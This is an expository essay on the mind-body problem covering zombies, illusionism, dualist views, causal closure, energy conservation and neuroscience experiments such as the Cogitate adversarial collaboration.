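A zombie in philosophy is a creature physically identical to a person, down to the last molecule, that has no experience at all. It winces, complains of toothache and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* remarks, may spend a good deal of time discussing consciousness. Let P stand for all the truths of microphysics and Q for some truth about experience, for instance that you are in pain. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, sets out the argument as follows:

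1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, materialism is false.
4. Therefore materialism is false.

A scenario is "conceivable" here if no amount of careful reasoning would reveal a contradiction in it. Philosophers call this ideal conceivability, and it requires more than being able to picture the scenario. "Possible" means that the world could have been that way, perhaps with different laws of nature. Chalmers doesn't think that zombies exist or that our laws of nature allow them. He borrows an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke to argue that if God could have made a world of zombies, then after making all the physics of our world, God had to do something more to add consciousness. Premise 3 follows from what most materialists mean by materialism, so the dispute is about the first two.

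Jackson (1982) thought Mary the better argument because premise 1 relies on an intuition that some people sincerely say they don't have. He cited Robert Kirk as a philosopher who had lost it. According to Sepetyi (2021), Kirk introduced zombies in 1974 as part of an argument against materialism, but later argued that the idea is incoherent. Sepetyi finds two main faults in Kirk's later argument. Kirk assumes that beliefs and other cognitive states are physical, which a believer in zombies can deny, and he combines parts of different scenarios, each of which is coherent on its own.

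Materialists who define consciousness by what it does reach the same result more directly. For them, a creature that can do everything we do is conscious, so a zombie that does the same without being conscious is a contradiction, like a stretch of DNA that does everything a gene does but isn't a gene. They often point to the vitalists, who wrongly thought that physics could never explain life. Chalmers answers that the vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could account for growth and reproduction, and that once biologists found those mechanisms, nothing else about life needed explaining. He says there does appear to be something else to explain about consciousness, and that his opponents need an argument that this appearance is misleading.

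A more cautious materialist may say that we can conceive of zombies now only because we don't know enough. In 1644 Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as prime, and none of his readers could see a contradiction in that. But the number is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, so the contradiction was there all along. The idea of a zombie might likewise contain a contradiction that better physics or longer reasoning would expose.

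Chalmers replies that any physics, however it develops, will describe only how things are arranged in space and time and how that arrangement changes. From such descriptions we can deduce further truths about arrangement and change, some of them very surprising, but nothing else. Truths about experience are of a different kind, he argues, so we cannot deduce them from physics. The argument depends on this difference, which anyone who defines consciousness by what it does will deny. They will say that truths about experience are very complicated truths about arrangement and change, so the argument leaves the original disagreement unresolved.

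### Water, H₂O and pain

Most materialists who reject the zombie argument reject premise 2, and their favourite example is water. Chemists discovered by experiment that water is H₂O, and before then anyone could coherently suppose that it was something else. Yet if water is H₂O, it is H₂O in every possible world, just as Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens in every world where he exists. So some things are conceivable but impossible, and pain without C-fibre firing, or without whatever brain state pain turns out to be, may be one of them.

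Kripke had worked out this account of water himself, and he denied that it helps with pain. Levine, in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, presents Kripke's point as an asymmetry between the two cases. When we try to imagine water that isn't H₂O, we imagine a liquid that fills the lakes and tastes like water but has some other composition. Such a liquid could have existed, and our only mistake was to call it water. We cannot correct the description in this way when we imagine pain without C-fibres, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

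Chalmers turns this into a general principle that whenever something is conceivable, there is a possible world that would make it true if that world turned out to be ours. For "water is not H₂O", that world is the one with the other liquid. For "there is no experience", it is a world without experience, since nothing that feels conscious could fail to be conscious. The principle therefore implies that there is a possible world that matches ours in the structure of its physics but contains no experience. Chalmers allows his opponents one reply, which is that this world might lack some hidden inner nature that our particles have and physicists' equations don't describe, and that experience might depend on this nature. He considers that view different from ordinary materialism and much more radical.

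Chalmers also objects to the comparison with water. Someone who knew everything about the world's physics could deduce that water is H₂O by working out which substance behaves as water does, but could not deduce in the same way that C-fibre firing hurts. The materialist therefore has to accept the link between them as a basic principle, he argues, and elsewhere in science such principles are laws of nature. Laws connect distinct things, so this one would be a psychophysical law and dualism would be true. Chalmers says that calling the link an identity looks like theft compared with honest toil. David Papineau replies that identities never need explaining. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that even the facts about water follow from physics by reasoning alone. Experiments can't decide between an identity and a law, because both imply the same correlations between brain states and reports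 of pain.

### Phenomenal concepts

Perhaps the materialist's most promising answer is to accept that pain is unlike water and explain the difference by how we think about each. We acquire a phenomenal concept by having an experience and apply it by recognizing that experience, as when you think "that feeling again". Brian Loar argued that such a concept picks out an experience directly, whereas we think of water through properties such as being wet and filling lakes. If a phenomenal concept and a neurological one pick out the same brain state, but no reasoning leads from one concept to the other, we can conceive of one applying without the other. We would then find zombies conceivable even if materialism were true. The intuition that zombies are conceivable would be about as probable under materialism as under dualism, so it would be little evidence for either.

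Chalmers objects that explaining the psychology behind an intuition does not show that the intuition is mistaken. We could explain in a similar way why we think there might be red squares, and there might well be red squares. Against Loar, he argues that when other recognitional concepts turn out to refer to the same thing as a scientific concept, they do so through some feature that the thing happens to have. Loar holds that the concept of pain refers without any such feature, and Chalmers replies that this leaves no reason to expect it to refer to the same thing as a scientific concept.

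He later generalized this into a dilemma for any version of the strategy. The dilemma depends on whether we can conceive of a physical duplicate of ourselves that lacks C, where C is whatever feature of our minds explains the gap.

- If we can, then C is itself something that physics leaves unexplained, and the materialist has exchanged one gap for another.
- If we cannot, then zombies have C too. But zombies do not know what red looks like, since nothing looks like anything to them, and so C cannot explain the knowledge that we have and they lack.

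Some materialists accept that we can conceive of a duplicate without C, and say we should expect this when we describe C using phenomenal concepts. Others say that they set out to explain why people find experience irreducible to physics, which a zombie would do too. In the same interview, Stoljar includes the appeal to phenomenal concepts among the replies he thinks fail.

Keith Frankish attacks premise 2 from another direction in *The Anti-Zombie Argument*. He asks us to conceive of an anti-zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that is conscious but has nothing non-physical about it. If whatever is conceivable is possible, anti-zombies are possible. In their world, physics alone is enough for experience, and since their physics is the same as ours, it must be enough here too. The principle used to argue against materialism can therefore also be used to argue for it. Zombies and anti-zombies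 cannot both be possible, so if the principle holds, the idea of at least one of them contains a hidden contradiction. A defender of zombies will say it is the anti-zombie, but has to give a reason beyond the fact that zombies seem conceivable, because anti-zombies seem conceivable to many people too.

### Illusionism

The Mary and zombie arguments both assume that there are phenomenal properties for the physical facts to leave out. Illusionists, most famously Dennett and Frankish, deny that such properties exist. They agree that people in pain wince, want it to stop and sincerely say that it has an indescribable feel. But they think introspection misleads people about that feel, much as a straight stick looks bent in water.

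In *Quining Qualia* (1988), Dennett introduces qualia as the ways things seem to us, such as the look of a glass of milk at sunset. He then argues that nothing has the special properties philosophers have attributed to qualia, such as being private and beyond error. In one of his examples, two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, no longer like the coffee they once loved. Chase says that the coffee tastes the same but his standards have changed. Sanborn says that his standards are the same but the coffee now tastes different to him. If each man knew the felt taste directly and without error, neither could be wrong about this. Dennett argues that either could be. Chase's memory of the old taste may have drifted, for example, and psychologists might be better able than Chase to find out whether it has. The example is effective against the idea that we are infallible about our experiences, but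 it does much less to show that the coffee has no taste for Chase today.

The usual reply is that an illusion of pain would hurt. We can separate how the stick looks from how it is, but how pain seems is the very thing that needs explaining. Chalmers says that we believe in experience because of something like observation, not because we need it to explain what other people do. A complete account of why people talk about experience might remove any reason to believe in it that comes from watching others, but each person would still have the reason from their own case. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (Li and Zhang, 2025) reports a further objection from Galen Strawson and Chalmers that illusionists must still explain why some neural structures produce the illusion and others do not, which is nearly the original problem.

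The illusionist can answer that "seems" can mean either that something feels a certain way or only that someone judges it to be so. A brain could judge that it has indescribable feelings without having any, and such judgements are ordinary events that neuroscientists can study. On the second reading, the illusion still has to be explained, but explaining it is one of the easy problems.

People who disagree about tables and chairs can usually use evidence that both sides accept, such as that there appears to be a desk. Illusionists and their opponents can't do this, because they disagree about what an appearance is. If my evidence is that I feel pain, that evidence has a probability of zero under illusionism, so a single headache refutes the theory. But illusionism predicts as well as any other theory that I judge myself to be in pain, if that is my evidence instead. More data would not tell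 us which of these to count as the evidence.

### How philosophers divide

The latest large survey of philosophers dates from 2020. According to the forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, it mainly targeted regular staff at philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries, along with philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. The table uses figures from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* to show the percentage of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could choose more than one.

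| Question | Answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | physicalism 52%, non-physicalism 32%, other 17% | 1,733 |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | yes 62%, no 30%, other 8% | 998 |
| Consciousness | functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8%, eliminativism 5%, other 29% | 1,020 |
| Zombies | conceivable but not possible 37%, possible 24%, inconceivable 16%, other 24% | 1,610 |

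Panpsychists hold that experience is found throughout nature, and eliminativists hold that consciousness does not exist. More philosophers believe in a hard problem than reject materialism, so a fair number of materialists must think the problem is real. Among those who gave a definite answer about zombies, the largest group accepts premise 1 and rejects premise 2, and only about one in six rejects premise 1. According to PhilPapers, these figures should not be compared directly with those of its 2009 survey, which covered a different population. A survey cannot settle whether zombies are possible, though Jackson remarked in 1982 that when intuitions about possibility are in question, we can often do no better than count opinions.

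### The part that experiments can reach

None of the premises about Mary or zombies is a laboratory result, and it is hard to see how one could be. The closest real person to Mary was Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist whom Chalmers mentions in a footnote. Nordby had no cones in his retinas and so saw no colours. Suppose doctors had given him working cones and he had looked at a tomato and said, "So that is what red is like." A dualist would have expected this. So would Lewis, who would say that Nordby had gained an ability, and so would a materialist who thinks that he had come to know an old fact in a new way. Dennett would have pointed out that Nordby was far from knowing every physical fact. Zombies are even harder to study by experiment, because a zombie by definition passes every test that a person does.

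Experimenters can work on the related question of why people say that there is a hard problem. Chalmers named this question the meta-problem of consciousness in 2018. Li and Zhang describe it as a new kind of easy problem closely connected to the hard one. Saying that experience is mysterious is behaviour, so it should have a mechanism like any other behaviour. Jackson's suggestion about quick relational information and Loar's about recognitional concepts are candidate explanations, although neither philosopher proposed his as a hypothesis for laboratory testing.

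Psychologists can begin by finding out who has the intuition and about what. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness* reports a survey that gave people the same statements about consciousness and digestion, such as that each consists of something physical or that physical processes are enough to produce it. Participants generally judged digestion to be physical, which provides a baseline for their answers about consciousness. Such a survey can measure how common the intuition is without showing whether it is true.

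Li and Zhang propose a bolder test with a machine that has never received any information about consciousness. If it described its inner states as, for example, impossible to put into words or to reduce to physics, they would conclude that it was conscious. They exclude existing language models because their training data is full of human writing about consciousness. A success would be good evidence that a physical mechanism can produce talk of a hard problem without copying it from us. It would not so easily show that the machine was conscious. An illusionist would take the result as proof that such talk doesn't require phenomenal properties, and a dualist who thinks zombies are possible would say that the machine might be one.

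The answer to the meta-problem could still matter for dualism. If neuroscientists traced every cause of someone's saying "there is something it is like to see red" and found only ordinary physics, that would count against dualists who think a non-physical mind makes us say those words. Dualists who think, as Jackson did in 1982, that qualia have no physical effects would have predicted this result, but they would have to explain how our talk about experience can be right when experience plays no part in causing it.

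## Kinds of dualism and what each predicts

Suppose physicists could calculate, from the known laws alone, what every particle in a person's brain will do over the next second. Materialists expect the real particles to match the calculation, or expect that any discrepancy would also turn up outside living bodies. Non-materialists disagree with one another about whether the particles would match, and their answers determine which of their views an experiment could prove wrong.

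Interactionists say the calculation would sometimes fail. They hold that the brain affects experience and experience affects the brain, so the laws of physics do not fix everything the particles do. Descartes is the most famous interactionist, but the view does not require souls. Chalmers points out that a property dualist can also hold it, if the non-physical properties of a brain help to move its matter. Koksvik's *In Defence of Interactionism* (2006) quotes David Lewis, who thought interactionism false but praised it for "daring to face empirical refutation".

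Epiphenomenalists hold, as Jackson did in 1982, that experiences have no physical effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) recounts T. H. Huxley's comparison of the mind to a steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the work of the locomotive. A person who touches a hot stove withdraws the hand before feeling the pain. Epiphenomenalists think that one brain event causes both the movement and the pain in slower cases too, which sounds absurd because the pain seems so obviously to cause the movement. Biologists can sometimes test whether one thing causes another or both have a common cause. They know that mice do not inherit short tails from the shortness of their parents' tails, because cutting the parents' tails without changing their genes does not shorten the tails of the young. The corresponding experiment on pain would remove the pain and leave the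 brain exactly as it was, which nobody can do if psychophysical laws tie the two together.

Chalmers's naturalistic dualism treats experience as a basic feature of the world, like mass or charge, and holds that psychophysical laws connect it to physical states. If these laws run only from physical states to experience, brains would obey ordinary physics. But the laws might also run from experience to physical states. In 1996 Chalmers set that possibility aside partly because it seemed to conflict with physics, but he later called this argument "much too glib".

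Russellian monism holds that experience depends on the hidden inner nature of matter. Chalmers left this view open to critics of the zombie argument. Bertrand Russell noticed that physics describes things by their relations. Mass, for example, is described as a tendency to resist acceleration. Russellian monists suggest that the inner nature of whatever has this tendency is experience, or some simpler ingredient of experience. Those who choose experience itself are panpsychists. On either version, experience can have a causal role without any change to the equations of physics, because it is what the equations are about. The main difficulty, called the combination problem, is that nobody knows how the inner natures of billions of particles could add up to one person's unified experience.

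| View | What experience does in the brain | Would the brain depart from the known laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Interactionism | helps to cause physical events | yes |
| Epiphenomenalism | nothing | no |
| Overdetermination | causes events that also have sufficient physical causes | no |
| Naturalistic dualism | depends on which way the psychophysical laws run | not necessarily |
| Russellian monism and panpsychism | forms the inner nature of the brain's matter | usually no |

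If neuroscientists confirmed that brains obey the known physical laws in every detail, interactionism would become much less probable, but the relative odds of materialism and the views marked "no" would not change.

### The causal closure argument

Many materialists think that scientists have already done enough of this work. Their argument has three premises, which *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism* sets out roughly as follows:

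1. Mental events cause physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. (This is causal closure, and it is the premise that physicists and physiologists can investigate.)
3. The physical effects of mental events do not systematically have two independent causes.
4. Therefore mental events are physical, or at least not separate from the physical.

Each kind of dualist rejects a different premise. Epiphenomenalists reject premise 1, so they have to deny that thirst causes anyone to go to the fridge for a beer. In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) describes epiphenomenalism as the least that anyone who rejects materialism must accept. Overdeterminists reject premise 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) objects to both views on the grounds that nature offers no other example of effects that never cause anything, or of effects that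 always have two independent causes. Interactionists have to reject premise 2. Russellian monists can accept all three premises because they hold that an experience belongs to the physical cause.

Hempel's dilemma about the word "physical" seems to threaten that premise as well. Papineau answers by defining physics as whatever science fully explains events like a stone falling or an arm moving. Physics is then complete by definition, and the claim that matters is that it will not need mental categories, which Papineau says is an empirical claim. Psychokinesis would refute it, and so would an arm movement that no account of muscles and neurons could explain without mentioning what the person wanted.

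### What physiologists did not find

Scientists have changed their minds about closure several times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which takes its history from Papineau. In the mechanical philosophy of the early seventeenth century, matter moved only when other matter struck it. Leibniz saw that this left Descartes's immaterial mind no way to affect matter. Newton's physics allowed forces as well as collisions, and early Newtonians listed mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism. In the mid-nineteenth century, the conservation of energy counted against mental forces that arose spontaneously, since they might create energy, but it still allowed mental forces that followed strict laws. The phrase "nervous energy" survives from a time when people thought that the mind stored up energy and released it in action.

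Physiologists then spent much of the twentieth century studying living bodies, especially nerve cells, in detail. They found no physical effect that required a force not found elsewhere in nature. By the middle of the century, few scientists believed in special mental forces, and in the 1950s philosophers began to publish arguments for materialism that relied on closure.

In *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, Montero and Papineau (2005) infer from this failure to find mental forces that none exist. They call the inference an induction and accept that it could be wrong. They raise the worry that physiologists might have looked with the wrong methods, just as never having seen a bat in my cellar is poor evidence that it has none if I have only been there by day. They answer that no other method has found a mental force either. They do not try to show that the search was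 thorough, which they say would be a substantial empirical task.

How much the failure to notice mental forces counts against interactionism depends on how strong those forces are supposed to be. Suppose someone gives interactionism and its denial even odds. If mental forces would have had a 90% chance of being noticed by now had they existed, the failure to notice them lowers the probability of interactionism to about 9%. If they are so slight that the chance was only 10%, the probability falls to about 47%. The evidence therefore counts heavily against the strong forces that many interactionists believed in during the nineteenth century, but very little against a tiny influence on a few cells.

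Papineau would probably find this too generous. He remarks that if minds filled gaps in physics, physicists could find plenty of anomalies inside people's heads and would not need expensive particle accelerators to produce them. But small anomalies would be harder to detect in a living brain, which is warm, crowded and very hard to measure, than in an accelerator built to make them visible.

A search for extra forces could also miss a mind that acted through chance events. In the standard formulation of quantum mechanics, a physical system is usually in a superposition, a combination of several possible states. The superposition evolves smoothly until someone measures the system, and then it collapses into one of those states. Physicists do not agree on what counts as a measurement. Chalmers suggests that conscious observation might cause the collapse, though he notes that other interpretations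 don't require the mind to play this role, and that experiments might one day distinguish between the interpretations.

It is less clear what a mind could achieve in this way. A materialist can restate closure as the claim that earlier physical conditions fix the chances of every physical event. If the mind leaves those chances alone, wanting to raise your arm does not change how likely you are to raise it. If the mind changes them, brain events will depart from the statistics that quantum mechanics predicts, and enough measurements would reveal the difference. Chalmers acknowledges the problem and thinks an interactionist could either accept the departure or settle for a mind whose influence is random.

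### Does a mind that moves matter break the conservation of energy?

An older objection, if sound, would refute interactionism without any search of the brain. Leibniz argued in the 1690s that a soul could not move matter without violating the conservation of momentum and of *vis viva* (mass times the square of speed, a precursor of energy). He remained a dualist and concluded that God had arranged for mind and body to run in parallel. Later writers used the argument against dualism itself. Dennett wrote that philosophers widely regard the conflict with standard physics as dualism's "inescapable and fatal flaw".

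Pitts (2020), in *Conservation of Energy*, replies that the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove, because energy conservation depends on a further condition. Take a particle of mass m and speed v that moves along a line and has potential energy V(x, t) at position x and time t. Its total energy is:

E = ½mv² + V(x, t)

The force on the particle is −∂V/∂x. Putting this into Newton's second law and differentiating E gives:

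dE/dt = ∂V/∂t

The particle's energy stays constant if the potential energy at each place does not change with time, as Lagrange stated in 1811. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved, much more generally, that whenever the laws stay the same under some continuous shift (a symmetry), a corresponding quantity is conserved. That quantity is energy if the laws are the same at all times, and momentum if they are the same in all places. She also proved the converse, so if the laws lack the symmetry, the quantity is not conserved.

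A mind that acts on a brain breaks the symmetry. A person's decision to eat pizza affects their brain today but has no effect on Mars a hundred years ago. Pitts treats such a mind as an extra potential V that varies over time, so ∂V/∂t is not zero in the brain while the mind is acting, and the brain's energy changes. Anyone who insists that energy is conserved in brains is therefore assuming that no mind acts on them. Measurements on steam engines and refrigerators don't test this assumption, because dualists don't claim that minds act on those machines.

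Some interactionists, such as C. D. Broad, have tried to keep conservation as well. Pitts thinks this fails because conservation in modern physics is local. If ρ is the energy per unit of volume and J is the flow of energy, then at every place and time:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = 0

Energy is conserved locally, meaning that the energy in any small region changes only by the amount that crosses its boundary. A soul therefore could not make up for energy it added to a brain by removing some elsewhere. But because conservation is local, an equation that failed only inside brains would still hold in stars and refrigerators. This counts against the philosopher Mario Bunge's warning that physics, chemistry, biology and even economics would collapse if mind moved matter. The amounts of energy involved could also be small. Nineteenth-century physicists compared the mind to a finger on a trigger, which releases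 far more energy than it supplies.

A dualist might still keep energy conserved by giving the mental force its own potential energy and unchanging laws, like those of the old nervous energy. Pitts thinks this misrepresents minds, which respond to reasons and desires, not to pressures. He also allows that general relativity gives Leibniz's objection some force. Einstein's equations for gravity have no solution if energy appears in matter from nowhere, so an interactionist who accepts such gains has to revise the theory of gravity as well as the theory of nerve cells. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) asks whether a failure of conservation is an objection to interactionism or just a consequence that its supporters can accept. Outside general relativity, it looks like a consequence they can accept. Whether conservation actually fails depends on what happens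 in brains, so the energy objection adds little to the evidence from physiology.

### James's argument from pleasure and pain

Epiphenomenalists can accept everything physiologists have found, but they have more trouble with evolution. A simple objection is that consciousness could not have evolved if it had no effects. Chalmers answers that natural selection favours certain brain processes, and that psychophysical laws then produce the experiences that go with them.

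William James made a more precise objection in 1879. We generally enjoy what is good for us, such as eating when hungry, and dislike what harms us, such as burning a hand. If feelings affect behaviour, evolution can explain this match, because creatures that enjoyed burning themselves would soon have died. But if feelings have no effects, a creature that enjoyed burns could still pull its hand away as fast as we do and have just as many offspring. Selection could not remove such a creature, so on the epiphenomenalist view the match looks like luck.

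How lucky the match would be depends on the psychophysical laws. Suppose that there are ten kinds of feeling and that each could as easily have been pleasant as unpleasant. The chance that all ten would match is 1 in 1,024, so the match would be strong evidence against epiphenomenalism. But a single law might govern all ten by attaching pleasure to whatever brain process makes an animal repeat an action. The ten feelings would then either all match or all fail to match, and the chance of a match would be 1 in 2.

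The philosopher William Robinson defends epiphenomenalism along similar lines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He distinguishes the sensory system, which registers the food or the flame, from the reward system, which makes an animal repeat or avoid what it just did. Both systems affect behaviour, so natural selection can coordinate them. Robinson adds that "pleasure" refers to the experience that reward events produce. This definition guarantees that we use the right word, but it doesn't explain why the experience feels good. If reward events had produced what we now call agony, the definition would count that as pleasure.

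James's argument favours materialism at least as much as interactionism, since a pain that is a brain state has the effects of that brain state. Functionalists need almost no further explanation of why pain goes with avoidance, because they define pain partly by the avoidance it causes. The match is harder to explain for an identity theorist who accepts Levine's explanatory gap, which leaves unexplained why that brain state feels bad.

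### Kent on new laws of physics

The physicist Adrian Kent has promoted James's argument since his 2000 essay *Night Thoughts of a Quantum Physicist*. There he concluded that the argument makes a "respectable case" for expecting new dynamical laws, which describe how physical systems change over time, although nothing else we know supports such new laws. In *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, Kent (2020) adds that the argument does not require us to imagine a neat swap of pleasures for pains. Epiphenomenalists cannot accept the obvious explanation of why we seek pleasure and avoid pain, which is that our minds and bodies evolved while acting on each other.

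Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, sorts the positions by whether they give reason to expect new laws connected with consciousness. He thinks James's argument and the arguments for dualism and panpsychism do, while those for epiphenomenalism and illusionism do not. The success of present physics in describing living creatures also gives no reason to expect such laws. Nobody has seen a dramatic anomaly, so any new effect would have to be very subtle. Kent gives a probability of 0.2 to new laws connected with consciousness, and 0.15 to laws that would also make an effective consciousness meter possible.

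Chalmers puts panpsychism on the other side, among the views that leave physics as it is. The disagreement may come from what each of them wants panpsychism to do. If a quark could have either of two inner natures and obey the same laws with both, then which one it has makes no difference to anything physicists can measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an argument of this kind to question whether Russellian monism gives our sensations any more influence than epiphenomenalism does. If it doesn't, James can ask why the matter in a burned man's brain has an inner nature that hurts. A panpsychist who wants feelings to explain the match may therefore need new laws, while one who only wants to find a place for experience does not.

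Kent admits that his own position has a serious difficulty. He is "still struggling" even to sketch a theory in which consciousness has effects and which explains why it seems so well adapted. New laws alone would not be enough. If a law made agony attract us, for example, evolution would have produced animals that found eating agonizing but did it eagerly. To explain why consciousness seems well adapted, a theory would have to make pain repel us because of how it feels, and the equations physicists use have no term for how anything feels.

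### The paradox of reports

Epiphenomenalism implies that when someone with toothache says "I am in terrible pain", the pain did not cause the words. The same physical causes would apparently have produced the same sentence in a zombie, along with all the published arguments for epiphenomenalism. Critics argue that you can know about something only if it caused your belief about it, so if epiphenomenalism is true, people cannot know about their own pains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this objection the most powerful reason for rejecting the view.

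Robinson denies that knowledge always needs this kind of causation. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. If one brain event causes a pain and also starts the process that ends in "I am in pain", then under normal conditions the words will not occur without the pain. Robinson thinks this connection makes the report reliable, and that interactionists rely on it too. *Self-Stultification Objection* replies that he is trying to shift the burden of proof to his opponents, and tries to shift it back. Baysan, in *Rejecting Epiphobia*, also defends epiphenomenalism against the charges that it rules out self-knowledge and control over our actions.

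Another reply appeals to how we learn words. A child learns "red" by hearing adults say it around red things, so her brain links the activity caused by seeing red with the activity caused by hearing the word. The visual activity also produces the sensation of red. As long as her brain works normally, she will say "red" when she has the sensation that red things usually give her, even if that sensation has no effect on what she says.

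Chalmers thinks that an experience of red is part of the belief that one is having it, so the experience does not need to cause the belief. His zombie twin would make the same sounds but would not have the same belief, and only Chalmers's belief would be justified. He concedes that this helps only the person who has the experience. Someone else who had just the two sets of reports might have no better reason to think Chalmers is conscious than to think the zombie is. Epiphenomenalists can still infer that other people feel pain, because other people have similar bodies and similar causes usually have similar effects. But Chalmers admits that the agreement between experiences and reports looks like a "lucky coincidence", since different psychophysical laws could have paired the same reports with quite different experiences. He suggests that our laws might somehow be the most natural ones,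 but accepts that epiphenomenalists still have to show this.

Michael Pauen pressed this point in 2006 by asking how epiphenomenalists know that there are any psychophysical laws. To find a law, you need to remember which experiences went with which physical events. But if experiences leave no trace in the brain, you would have the same memories whether or not the experiences had occurred. Alexander Staudacher replied that nobody has to prove they are not a brain in a vat before believing in tables, and that similar doubts arise for interactionists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt for materialists. Pain might be a neural property combined with a phase of the Moon, while memories depend on neural properties alone. People would then remember pains from nights when they had felt nothing, and no one could tell that these memories were false.

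## Experiments that could bear on materialism and dualism

Neuroscientists can look for the brain events that accompany pain, whatever connects the two. They call the smallest set of events that is enough for a particular experience its neural correlate. They usually keep a picture the same and compare people's brain activity when they notice it and when they don't. Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026), in *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, had volunteers play an absorbing video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. In a third of the trials, the game paused just after the picture vanished and the players said whether they had seen one. When they had, an electrical wave appeared about 220 to 270 milliseconds after the picture, and further signals followed between about 320 and 550 milliseconds. A later wave called the P3b, which some researchers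 had taken for a mark of consciousness, came only after the question. The researchers then trained a computer program to recognize the brain activity of players who had seen a picture, and used it to sort the trials without a question. The earlier signals appeared in those trials too but the P3b did not, so the P3b probably has more to do with reporting a picture than with seeing it.

Suppose this work succeeds completely, and neuroscientists publish a table that pairs every human experience with a brain state. An identity theorist will take each pairing to mean that the experience is the brain state. A naturalistic dualist will take it as an instance of a psychophysical law, and an epiphenomenalist will add that brain states cause experiences but not the reverse. All three expected pairings without exceptions, so the table would not change the relative odds of their views.

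Controlling the correlates wouldn't separate the views either. If surgeons could start and stop a toothache by switching its neural correlate on and off, identity theorists would say the surgeons were switching the toothache itself, and dualists would say they were switching its cause. To separate the two, someone would have to produce the brain state without the pain, which according to all three views will never happen in our world.

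The table would still count against the view that the mind does part of its thinking without the brain, as the effects of brain damage already do. Its length might also matter a little, because dualists such as Chalmers expect the basic psychophysical laws to be simple, like other basic laws. If the table consisted of thousands of pairings that no short rule could summarize, these dualists would have more to explain than identity theorists, who can accept that brains are messy.

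Neural correlates of consciousness also have practical uses, such as detecting awareness in unresponsive patients, that materialists and dualists can value for the same reason. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, describes how the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his team scanned a patient in a vegetative state, who was awake but showed no outward sign of awareness. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home, her brain responded just as healthy volunteers' brains did. Some later patients answered yes-or-no questions in this way.

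### The Cogitate experiment

Nobody is close to completing the table. In 1998 Christof Koch bet David Chalmers a case of wine that neuroscientists would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years, and in 2023 he conceded. According to Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness*, he conceded partly because of results from Cogitate, an "adversarial collaboration" in which supporters of rival theories agreed in advance on what would count against each theory.

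One was the modern form of Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain playing an important part. The other was Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. A number called Φ (phi) measures this power. Tononi and his colleagues think the network with the most Φ in a human brain is probably towards the back of the cortex.

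Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the outcome in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. Their 256 participants watched for a few rare targets among faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which appeared one at a time for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and recorded the magnetic fields around the heads of another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. People who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data. All participants could see the pictures clearly, so poor visibility could not explain a missing signal.

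| What the researchers looked for | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity that reveals what the person sees | best at the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front | present in the prefrontal cortex too | both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned |
| Activity while the picture stays on the screen | the back stays active throughout | the prefrontal cortex responds when the picture appears and again when it goes | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration, while none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both responses |
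| Synchrony between areas | lasting, within the back | brief, between the back and the prefrontal cortex | neither, on the measure agreed in advance |

The missing response when the picture vanished was the most serious result for workspace theory. The participants plainly noticed the change, and the researchers found such responses elsewhere in the brain, so their instruments could detect them. IIT's prediction about duration did better, but its prediction about synchrony failed. That failure is less certain because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Using a second measure, which they had not chosen in advance as decisive, the researchers did find the brief link to the prefrontal cortex.

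Neither camp gave up its theory. As Ferrante and colleagues point out, the experiment tested claims about where in the brain each theory's mechanism is, and a theorist can propose a different location and keep the mathematics. Owen and Melvyn Goodale complain in an October 2026 paper in *Neuron*, reported by Highfield, that theories this abstract can be made to fit almost any result. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) note in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that several other theories share the predictions that failed, so an experiment of this kind counts against a type of prediction more than against any one theory.

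More collaborations are under way. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, describe an experiment on whether people see a vanished target again sooner when they move their eyes to it than when the display moves to give their eyes the same input. They were still collecting data in December 2025. A companion study, *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, tests IIT's prediction that differences in the brain's wiring distort a person's sense of space even where no neurons are firing. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to compare the two theories again in monkeys and mice.

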